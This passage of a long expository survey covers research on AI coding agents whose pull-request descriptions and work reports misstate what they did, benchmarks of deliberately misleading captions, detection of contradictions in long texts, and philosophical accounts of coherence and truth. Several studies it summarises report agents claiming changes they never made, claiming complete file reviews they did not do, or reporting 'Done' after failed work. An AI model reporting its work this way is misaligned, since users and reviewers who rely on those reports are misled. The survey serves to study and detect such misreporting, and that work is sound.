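This pull request is flagged because its score is below the threshold of 0.61. A complete mismatch of file types always leads to a flag, since the other two parts add up to at most 0.60. A complete failure on only scope or only task type does not always lead to one, since the remaining parts can still add up to 0.70.

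None of the three parts depends on what the code does. If the agent had added an empty test file, the file-type value could rise to 1.0 and the score to 0.91, although the client would be no better tested.

To choose the threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.892). A threshold of 0.61 gave the best F1, which balances precision (the share of flags that are right) against recall (the share of misaligned cases that are flagged). For this purpose they counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned, so a flag should indicate a clear mismatch.

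They also tried an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, but only about 8% of its flags in the labelled set were correct.

### Which pull requests the score flagged

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not |
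|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot wrote 12% of the pull requests but received 58% of the flags. Without its pull requests, the overall rate would be 0.8%, so that rate depends heavily on Copilot's share of the dataset.

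The researchers then read another 374 flagged pull requests and sorted all 432 faulty descriptions they had found by kind of fault. The most common, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description includes a change the agent never made. Significant changes were missing from 22.0% of the descriptions, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These shares partly reflect the search method. The researchers had chosen more than a third of the pull requests they read because of a low score, and the score is better at detecting an absent test file than a wrong statement about an edited one.

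Among Copilot's faulty descriptions, 74.0% had phantom changes. The way Copilot works may explain many of them. It opens a draft pull request when it starts a task, and it used to take the user's prompt as the first title, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). When it finishes, it updates the description with a summary of changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that in 99% of Copilot pull requests that included tests, the commits (saved sets of changes) present at the opening modified no files.

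If Copilot stops partway, a plan can remain in the description even though the diff is empty. "Add retries" can be an instruction, an intention or an account of finished work, so the plan is not a false report. Gong and colleagues don't count how many phantom changes arose this way, but they advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which fits this explanation.

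### How many mismatches the score missed

On the 600 labelled cases, precision was 0.742 and recall 0.548. Those rates correspond to 31 flags, 23 of them correct, and 19 misaligned descriptions that the score missed. The 1.7% is therefore the share of pull requests that the score flagged, not the share with misleading descriptions.

The labels allow only a rough estimate of the share of pull requests with misaligned descriptions. If 74.2% of the 406 flags are right, about 301 flagged descriptions are misaligned. If those are 54.8% of all misaligned descriptions, the total is about 550, or 2.4% of the pull requests. The unflagged cases give a higher estimate. In the labelled set, 19 of 569 unflagged descriptions were misaligned. The same rate among all 22,841 unflagged pull requests would add about 760 to the 301, bringing the total to 4.6% of the pull requests.

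The two estimates differ because the labelled set isn't a random sample. Gong and colleagues chose it to cover the range of scores, so it has about three times the overall proportion of flagged cases. The true share of clear mismatches is probably above 1.7% by either calculation, not counting partially aligned descriptions.

### Acceptance and merge times

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, because maintainers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% and 82%, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code individually could easily be due to chance.

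The link between flags and rejection remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change. But the study is observational, and maintainers may have rejected an unfinished pull request because it contained nothing worth merging, in which case they would have rejected it even with a better description.

The merge times are weaker evidence. Flagged pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge, against 16.0 for unflagged ones, and Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request. However, their averages for individual agents range from 6.1 to 38.6 hours, which is too low to give an overall average of 55.8. The agent figures cover 112 of the 115 merged flagged pull requests, so the other three were apparently slow enough to raise the overall average that far. Without them the average is about 34 hours, against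 about 13 for unflagged pull requests in the same breakdown.

### When the description matches and the code fails

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favourable result. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and found that the agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly more closely. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929. But the study covered only merged pull requests, and 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged were not merged. Ogenrwot and Businge also caution that similarity doesn't measure the quality of the code.

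A language model can compare a description with the changed lines. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested six open models on commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved set of changes. On average, the models caught 86% of the inconsistent messages but also flagged 36% of the consistent ones. At those rates, if 2% of a project's messages were inconsistent, only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

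Even a perfect comparison with the diff would miss code that is there but doesn't work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The calls were in the code, as described, but the routine created no tables because it discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

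Passing tests don't guarantee that an agent's report is accurate either. In another of their cases, an agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The pull request hadn't changed, because it drew on a contributor's separate copy and the agent had uploaded the work to the project's main repository.

Yang and colleagues checked individual claims in 435 work reports to users against the agents' records of commands and results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. That is far above Gong and colleagues' 1.7%, but the two figures measure different things, because Gong and colleagues scored whole descriptions and looked for clear mismatches.

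The fuller records also make automatic checking more accurate. Yang and colleagues built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right. When the same model had the same records but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

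Some tasks, such as reviewing files, leave no diff. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's log contained even one line found only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In the final reports for 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

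Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Someone reading only the report could not have told the two groups apart by their claims of completeness.

### Fulfilled, stated and actual intent

Smyth and colleagues defined a false report so that they didn't have to decide whether the agent meant to mislead. An agent may have lost track of the files it opened, training may have rewarded reports that sound complete, or the agent may have been trying to deceive the user. Any of these could produce the same log and the same report.

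Fulfilled intent is the part of the stated purpose that the work achieves. Actual intent is the aim that guided the person or agent that produced it. In the database example, the agent failed to fulfil its stated purpose, and nothing suggests a hidden aim. Conversely, a programmer who wants a way into a system can submit a change that fixes the advertised bug and also opens a security hole. A careful reviewer may find the hole in the diff, but the same lines could have been written by mistake.

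*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, defines deception by behaviour. An agent deceives if it gives the user a materially misleading account of the task, its actions or their outcome, judged by the record of what it did. Neither task failure nor honest uncertainty counts as deception by itself, and meeting the definition doesn't imply that the agent subjectively intended to deceive.

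*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers hidden aims from patterns across many answers. It pairs puzzles about chains of links, matched in size and comparable in difficulty, where one chain is intact and the other has a broken link. If a model does consistently better on one kind, the paper treats the gap as a sign of a hidden objective, such as a tendency to invent connections. The gap is evidence that the model favors one answer, but weaker evidence that it intends to deceive, because a habit of answering "connected" would also produce it.

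### DeceptionDecoded: misleading captions with a known purpose

Researchers can score guesses about actual intent only on examples where they already know the intent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore assigned the intent themselves in *Seeing Through Deception*. Their benchmark, DeceptionDecoded, has 12,000 image-caption pairs, each with a trustworthy article about the same event.

The study began with 2,000 real news items, each with a photograph, a caption and an article. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a news creator, chose up to three areas of society to influence, such as public health, and wrote a plan for doing so. Following the plan, it either rewrote the caption or wrote a prompt for an image generator. Each news item produced six versions, three with different captions and three with different images. In each set of three, one was faithful, one subtly misleading and one significantly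 misleading.

One photograph shows people laying flowers near the crash site of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. The subtly misleading caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent" to the site. The significantly misleading one says they "celebrate near the remains of a downed aircraft".

Three graduate students compared 240 of the altered items with the originals. Their majority verdict on whether an item was misleading matched the intended label for 99.2% of the captions and 89.2% of the images. Nearly all their disagreements were about subtle cases. For example, one caption changed "a wolf pack" in Yellowstone National Park to a "dangerous wolf pack" near popular hiking trails, and the students disagreed about whether this was misleading.

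Wu and colleagues gave 14 vision-language models, which take both images and text, three tasks:

- decide whether the creator had deliberately distorted the item;
- say whether the distortion was in the image or the caption;
- name the areas of society that the creator wanted to influence.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at the first task. The table gives its accuracy in percent when prompted to look for inconsistencies between the image, the caption and the article.

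| Altered part | Subtly misleading | Significantly misleading | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 72.0 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| Image | 53.3 | 73.9 | 80.3 |

Its average for altered images, 69.2%, was the highest of any model, but only 2.5 points above what a model would score by calling everything misleading (66.7%, because two of the three versions are misleading). Some small models called every item faithful and averaged 33.3%.

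The second task was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 73.9% of the items with significantly altered images as misleading, but correctly identified the image as the cause in only 51.9%. On the third task, the best F1 was 75.2% for captions and 55.1% for images. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well score higher.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much the models depended on the article. With only the photograph and the altered caption, GPT-4o detected 21.8% of the subtle distortions and 51.6% of the significant ones. Adding the article raised these rates to 70.2% and 93.3%. Most misleading captions fit their photographs well enough that the distortion was hard to see without an outside account of the event.

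Smaller models caught fewer misleading captions when they also saw a photograph that matched the caption. GPT-4o mini caught 36.8% of the subtly misleading captions when it had only the caption and the article, but 18.8% when it also had the photograph, which was genuine in these items. The researchers suggest that the agreement between the photograph and the caption masked the conflict with the article.

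The article can show that a caption is unfaithful, but not that somebody wanted to mislead. A careless editor might have written the caption about the wolves that way just to make it livelier. Every misleading item in DeceptionDecoded followed a plan to mislead, so a model could get a perfect score on the first task by detecting distortions, even if it couldn't tell deliberate ones from accidental ones.

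### Why a statement of purpose cannot certify itself

A creator's declaration of honest purpose doesn't settle the matter, because a dishonest creator can make the same declaration. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 captions are deliberately misleading, and that 90% of the honest captions and 90% of the misleading ones include the line "This caption is here to inform readers." Of the 900 captions with the line, 90 are misleading, the same one in ten as before. The line would be evidence of honesty only if honest creators were more likely to use it than dishonest ones, and the same is true of a second line added to support the first.

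Such assurances can nevertheless sway a checker. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the news came from reputable outlets and was unlikely to contain intentional distortions. GPT-4o's detection rate for misleading items fell from 71.1% to 29.3%, although the images, captions and articles were the same. When the added sentence instead told it to expect distortions, its accuracy on faithful items fell from 82.3% to 61.1%.

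A coding agent's admission of partial completion or failure is probably more credible than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 final reports that contained such an admission. In all nine reports with unsupported claims, the agent said the work was complete. The numbers are small, but an agent whose training rewards success also has little reason to invent a failure. Admissions could become less credible if training began to reward them for their own sake.

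A claim of success is more useful when the agent also says where the user can check it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real program, and then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. They propose that the agent should instead have described the test with the stand-in and said that it had not checked startup in the real program. The user could then have looked up the test result and tried the real program before relying on the plugin.

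## Contradictions inside a single document

A long report or story often has no article, diff or log to check it against. A checker can still compare the text's sentences with one another, but it first has to find the ones that contradict each other, which may be many pages apart.

### A second sentence for the same place

An early method, from 2023, checks for contradictions in text that chatbots wrote from memory. It uses one language model as both writer and analyst, though two different models can also fill these roles.

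1. The writer produces a text, such as a short biography.
2. For each sentence, the checker shows the writer the text up to that point and asks for another sentence about the same detail.
3. The analyst decides whether the original sentence and the new one contradict each other.
4. If they do, the analyst rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail.
5. The checker repeats the process on the revised text.

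Suppose the biography says "She was born in Leeds in 1961" and the writer's second attempt is "She was born in York in 1961". The analyst would shorten the sentence to "She was born in 1961".

ChatGPT contradicted itself in this way in 17.7% of its sentences. When ChatGPT was also the analyst, it detected them with an F1 score of about 80%. Online text could not have settled 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so the method can find errors that a web search would miss.

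However, the second sentence is not in the original biography, which mentions only Leeds and may be consistent. The 17.7% therefore measures how often the model gives conflicting answers about the same detail, much as sampling whole answers repeatedly does. It doesn't measure how often one sentence of a text contradicts another.

### Planted contradictions in articles and stories

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built *CONTRADOC* to measure how well models find contradictions that a reader could also find. They asked GPT-4 to pick statements from news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles and write a contradictory version of each. A program then put one new statement into each document. In 271 documents the new statement replaced the original and contradicted something elsewhere in the text, and in 178 it was added to the text. The program rejected edits that made the text less fluent, and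 two people checked each remaining document. The dataset has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without.

The table shows the eight types of contradiction, with examples shortened from the paper. The last column gives the share of each type that GPT-4 found when the researchers told it that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences.

| Type | Original statement | Contradicting statement | Found by GPT-4 |
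|---|---|---|---|
| Number | All the donors are between 20 and 45 | Lisa, who donates her kidney, is 70 | 87.7% |
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney | Zully never donated her kidney | 85.1% |
| Content | She gave it to a stranger | She gave it to a close friend | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married | Jane is Tom's sister | 72.0% |
| Outside fact | The road is in New York | The road is in California | 66.7% |
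| Opinion | The doctor called the project a breakthrough | The doctor said it had no impact | 61.4% |
| Cause | I slam the door | After I do that, the door opens | 55.6% |
| Emotion | The team searched for the boy worriedly | The team searched for the boy happily | 50.0% |

Some of the harder types are not strict contradictions, because a slammed door can bounce open and a doctor can change her mind. This may be partly why GPT-4 missed more of them.

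GPT-4's success also depended on how much of the search it had to do. When asked only whether a document contradicted itself, it answered yes for 8% of the documents that did. When it also had to quote its evidence, it identified the planted sentence in 35.6% of them. That rose to 70.2% when it was told that there was a contradiction and could name five sentences, and to 77.2% when it was given one of the two contradictory sentences and asked for the other. GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble finding the two sentences to compare than comparing them.

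People had the same difficulty. In a sample of 150 documents, half of which contained a planted contradiction, human readers found the planted sentence in 26.7% of the contradictory documents, and GPT-4 found it in 34.7%.

GPT-4 found distant contradictions more easily than close ones, the reverse of what Li, Raheja and Kumar expected. It found 89.0% of those more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of the closer ones and 50.7% of those within a single sentence. This is probably because the types of contradiction were unevenly distributed. Stories, for example, had more contradictions involving emotion, while Wikipedia articles had more involving number and negation, which are easier to find at any distance.

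### Why the search is hard

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sentences. A contradictory document in this dataset has about 38 sentences on average, or about 700 pairs. A report of 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs, and a novel of 6,000 sentences has about 18 million. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, checking the 200-sentence report would produce about 400 false alarms.

Comparing sentences in pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three sentences are considered together, like the one between the bridge notice's headline and its two dates. Checking every group of three in a 200-sentence report would take 1,313,400 comparisons.

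A checker also has to identify who each sentence is about. "Maria", "Dr Lopez", "the director" and "his mother" may all be the same person, and a program that doesn't link them will miss the contradiction if the text gives her two different birth dates. If it links names too freely, it will merge two people called Lopez and report a false contradiction. In the kidney example, it has to identify Lisa as one of "the donors" before it can flag her age as a contradiction.

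### Extracting the sentences that clash

Telling an editor only that a 200-sentence document contradicts itself is of little use, so Tan and colleagues use three measures to score the list of sentences that a model returns as evidence. Suppose a document has two planted sentences, A and B, and the model returns A, C and D.

- The evidence hit is 0, because it counts only if the list contains every planted sentence.
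- Evidence precision is 1/3, because one of the three returned sentences was planted.
- Evidence recall is 1/2, because the model found one of the two planted sentences.

All three measures are necessary because a model could get a perfect hit score by returning the whole document, or perfect precision by returning one correct sentence and missing the rest. For the *CONTRADOC* documents, the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, but only the planted one counts as correct, so a model that quotes exactly the two contradictory sentences gets only 50% precision.

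Their method for finding more evidence is called redact-and-retry. The model identifies the contradictory sentences, a program removes them from the document, and the model searches what is left. This continues until the model reports no further contradiction. A final prompt can then have the model filter the collected sentences, keeping at least one.

Tan and colleagues tested it on the *CONTRADOC* documents and on longer ones with two planted sentences each, which they made by joining pairs of contradictory documents. The results below are for GPT-4o.

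| Method | Planted sentence found, single documents | Both planted sentences found, joined documents | Average sentences returned, single / joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.6% | 0% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Redact-and-retry | 63.4% | 35.1% | 6.4 / 7.9 |
| Redact-and-retry with filter | 57.1% | 5.4% | 2.3 / 2.5 |

The paper recommends the filtered version as the best compromise, but its gains over a single request are small. On single documents it raised the hit rate by 3.5 percentage points and precision from 26.7% to 28.9%. On joined documents the filter removed most of what the retries had found, possibly because it receives only the list of suspicious sentences, without the document around them. For an editor who wants to find every conflict, the unfiltered version is the better choice, since reading eight sentences out of an average of 76 seems a reasonable amount of work.

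Redact-and-retry does not reduce false alarms, because the first request decides whether a document counts as contradictory. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents, whereas GPT-4 had flagged almost no documents in the 2023 tests. Both models are now old, but the contrast suggests that how often a model flags documents can vary a great deal with the version and the prompt.

### Stories of up to 100,000 words

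Newer tests use much longer texts written by language models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, collects passages about things like dates, characters and places, compares them in pairs, and quotes both conflicting passages for each contradiction it finds.

GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, at 0.11 per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the weakest models had more than 3. Most of the errors concerned the order of events or details such as names, numbers and appearance. The average distance between a contradiction and the passage it contradicted was 31% of the story's length for errors about geography and about 5% for slips in narrative perspective.

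The true error rates are probably higher. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 550. Two professional web novelists found 171, but they read 200 stories in two days at a dollar per story and would probably have found more if they had read more slowly.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used the same error categories with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and got far higher counts. DOME, a system that writes stories from an outline, had 1.0 errors per 10,000 words in the earlier study and between 6.9 and 9.6 in theirs. The judge may not explain the whole gap, because the language models that wrote the stories may also have differed. Still, error rates from different checkers can't be compared directly.

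Wan and Chen also found that a judge reading a whole story reports too few contradictions in longer stories. In an early trial, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The longer stories looked more consistent because they had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions in five times as much text. To correct for this, Wan and Chen let the judge read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words.

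With this restriction, the judge reported all 120 contradictions that the researchers planted, including some between statements about 101,000 words apart. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones. Distance alone no longer seems to prevent a strong model from finding contradictions, at least when the conflicting statements are as explicit as these were. False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, the judge reported a quarter of them as the kind of contradiction being tested. It flagged 79% in total, mostly as a shift in style, because the inserted text stood out.

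Their story-writing system reduces contradictions by keeping a record of where each character is, what they know and own, what has happened, and which plot threads are still open. At 100,000 words, stories written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 7.2 reported errors per 10,000 words with this record and 11.8 with a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. Name confusions fell from 0.75 to 0.19. A checker could use a similar record, comparing each new sentence with the entry for the character it mentions instead of with thousands of earlier sentences.

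### Conflicts that are not mistakes

Wikipedia is a harder case because it has millions of articles and no single author. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) treats the English edition as one body of text. Its system, CLAIRE, takes a fact from an article, searches the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it, and bases its next search on the results.

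CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. This is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed other contradictions. In one example from the paper, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated it to 1492, the year he was born. More than half of the contradictions in the researchers' larger dataset involved numbers, and many of those numbers differed by only one.

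The other 21 flags were not confirmed. Many apparent contradictions are legitimate, as in these examples, which are invented except for the album title.

| Why both statements can stand | Example |
|---|---|
| Different speakers | The minister says the ban has ended. Her opponent says it is still in force. |
| A correction | An earlier version of this article said the bridge would close for six months. It will close for three. |
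| Change over time | The company had 40 employees in 2019. It now has 200. |
| Rounding | About 500 people came. The organisers counted 487. |
| Translation | The album is "DoriMusu 1". The album is "Dreams 1". |
| Two people with one name | John Smith died in 1850. John Smith opened the factory in 1902. |

Semnani and colleagues found that CLAIRE wrongly flagged differences in rounding, translation, time and belief as contradictions, as well as disagreements between scholars. All the systems they tested often confused people or things with the same name. On a test set of 478 facts, the best system had an AUROC of only 0.751.

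Some of these errors can arise when a checker splits a text into claims. "The company had 40 employees in 2019" may become "The company had 40 employees", which contradicts "The company has 200 employees" if both appear to describe the present. "The minister says the ban has ended" may become "The ban has ended". Each claim therefore has to keep its date and speaker. A news article that quotes both the minister and an opponent who disputes her claim is then consistent, even though one of them must be wrong about the ban.

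Some contradictions in fiction are deliberate. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish surprise endings or deliberately delayed information from errors. One of their examples of an error is a shy pupil, Sarah, who suddenly stands up and boasts to the class. But her classmates are "completely surprised by this unexpected behavior", so the change may well be intentional. In another example, a patient's hospital file and identity card show different names, which could be a mistake or the start of a mystery.

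### How a repair can delete the truth

Once a checker has found a contradiction, a program can easily remove it. Suppose a report on a train accident says in its summary, introduction and conclusion that 12 people were injured, while a table says 21. The correct number is 21. Each of these repairs makes the report consistent:

| Repair | What the report then says |
|---|---|
| Delete the minority figure | 12 people were injured, which is false |
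| Delete the majority figure | 21 people were injured, which is true |
| Delete both figures | Nothing about the number of injured |

A consistency check would pass all three versions. A program that follows the majority would choose the false one, even though the three mentions of 12 may all repeat a single typing error. This is the suppression of a correct minority report that He and colleagues warned about. Deleting both figures would remove the false one, but also the only correct one.

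The 2023 method can remove a true statement even from a document that has no contradictions. If the woman in the biography was born in Leeds, the original sentence was true and consistent with the rest of the text. The model's alternative, York, was wrong, and the repair removed the correct birthplace.

False alarms add to the losses. Deleting every fact that CLAIRE flagged in its random sample would have removed 44 facts, 21 of which had no confirmed contradiction. Some of the other 23 were probably the true statement in a real contradiction. Deleting whatever GPT-4o quoted in Tan and colleagues' single-request test would have cut about two sentences from each consistent document that the model flagged.

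When two statements contradict each other, keeping the earlier one is a sensible rule for fiction, where the author decides what is true. *Lost in Stories* treats earlier passages as the standard for later ones. The rule doesn't work for a report. If the summary comes first and gives the wrong number of injured, following the rule means changing a correct table to match the summary.

A safer program leaves both statements in place and shows them to someone who can consult the sources. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights a suspicious claim and links to the conflicting passages. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with it than without it in the same time. An editor would still have to look up when the Châtellerault title was granted to correct its date, because counting the articles that give each year wouldn't show which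 year is correct.

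## Why agreement between statements is not enough for truth

When several articles give the same date, their agreement is good evidence for it if each writer consulted a different archive, but poor evidence if the writers copied from one another. Philosophers have studied this difference for decades, mostly in debates about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together.

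Coherentism is one answer to the old puzzle that a belief seems to need a reason, that reason needs another, and so on without end. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about what a person plainly sees. Coherentists reject the idea of a chain. In the version that the philosopher Laurence BonJour defended in 1985, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, provided it is coherent enough, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system.

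### Isolation and alternative systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a standard objection to coherentism, the isolation objection, which holds that coherence is a relation among beliefs and so gives no reason to think that any of them matches the world. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a novel can be highly coherent, perhaps more so than reality.

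According to the alternative-systems objection, a coherent system has rivals that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. For example, the bridge notice is equally coherent whether it gives a three-month or a six-month closure, as long as the dates match. If coherence were enough, people who believed either version would be justified, although at most one is true.

Most coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience. BonJour called them "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, because a person has them without inferring them from anything else. They connect a person's system of beliefs to the world. Philosophers still disagree about whether these beliefs need some credibility of their own before their agreement counts as evidence, and they usually discuss this question using witnesses in place of beliefs.

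### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same circumstantial story" (quoted in Poston 2021, *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*). Lewis thought that each report might support the story only slightly, yet their agreement could make it highly probable, because false witnesses could have told so many other stories. But he insisted that each report must support the story at least a little. BonJour replied, in a passage Poston also quotes, that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", as long as the witnesses are genuinely independent.

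Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can settle the dispute. Let A be the claim that John was at the scene of a crime, and suppose its probability before anyone speaks (the prior) is 0.2. Each witness reports A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one report, E, the probability is:

P(A | E) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43

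Odds are easier to use when there are several reports. The odds of A start at 1 to 4. A report is three times as likely when A is true as when A is false, so each independent report triples the odds, first to 3 to 4, then to 9 to 4, then to 27 to 4. The table converts these odds back into probabilities and adds two other cases.

| Reports of A | Independent witnesses | Later reports are copies | Witnesses who report A with probability 0.4 either way |
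|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

A copied report adds nothing because, once the first witness has spoken, the copy is certain to follow whether A is true or false.

The last column shows BonJour's case, in which the witnesses are independent but have no individual credibility. If A is true in 200 of 1,000 such investigations, two witnesses both report A in 32 of those 200 and in 128 of the 800 where A is false. A is therefore true in 32 of the 160 cases of agreement. That is one in five, the same proportion as before the witnesses spoke, and it would stay the same if a hundred witnesses agreed.

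If witnesses are independent and no report alone changes the probability of its claim, their agreement doesn't change it either. The philosopher Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who make the same claim. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different facts, for example that a suspect owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal. Under the same conditions, the two reports together don't change the probability that both claims are true, however well the claims fit together.

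Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and two witnesses who saw nothing each name one at random. The chance that both name John is one in 10,000 whether or not he is guilty, so their agreement is no evidence against him. BonJour's view is tempting because agreement between guessers is still a striking coincidence.

Now suppose each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the culprit and otherwise guesses. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 1% to 11%. If two name him, it rises to 60%, and if three do, to 95%. Agreement on such a specific answer is strong evidence, as both philosophers thought, but only because each witness may have seen the culprit, as Lewis required.

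### What makes witnesses independent

The calculation for independent witnesses assumes conditional independence: once the truth of a claim is fixed, one report of it tells nothing more about whether another report will follow. In symbols, for two reports E₁ and E₂ of the same claim:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

Conditionally independent reports can still be related. In the first column of the table, the chance that the second witness reports A rises from 0.28 to 0.37 once the first witness has reported it. This happens because the first report makes A more likely to be true, and the second witness is more likely to report A if it is true. Olsson warns against confusing conditional independence with the absence of any such connection. Without that connection, it would be hard for good witnesses to agree.

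Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a murder story to show two ways sources can fail to be independent. One source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that is little reason to believe them if the sources agreed on the story beforehand. The same is true if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it, because there is then only one observation, even though nobody copied anybody.

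Dependence can also be partial. Suppose the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise reports independently. Two reports of A then raise its probability to 0.50, compared with 0.43 if the second witness always copies and 0.69 if they never do.

### Two measures of coherence

To find out whether more coherence means more truth, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence. The probability that all the claims are true is a poor measure. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses who both accuse Steve agree completely. If one witness instead says the culprit was "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", they agree much less. But in both cases, the probability that both claims are true is 0.1, because both are true only if Steve did it.

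The overlap measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed separately in 2002, divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It ranges from 0, when the claims cannot both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same situations.

Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the probability that both claims are true with what it would be if the claims were unrelated:

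Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A value of 1 means that the claims are unrelated, and a higher value means that each makes the other more likely.

| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve / Steve | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Steve, Martin or David / Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Steve, Martin or David / Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

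The overlap measure gives the same score whenever witnesses agree completely, whereas Shogenji's measure gives a higher score when they agree on something more specific. Olsson suggests that the overlap measure reflects how much claims agree, and Shogenji's how striking the agreement is.

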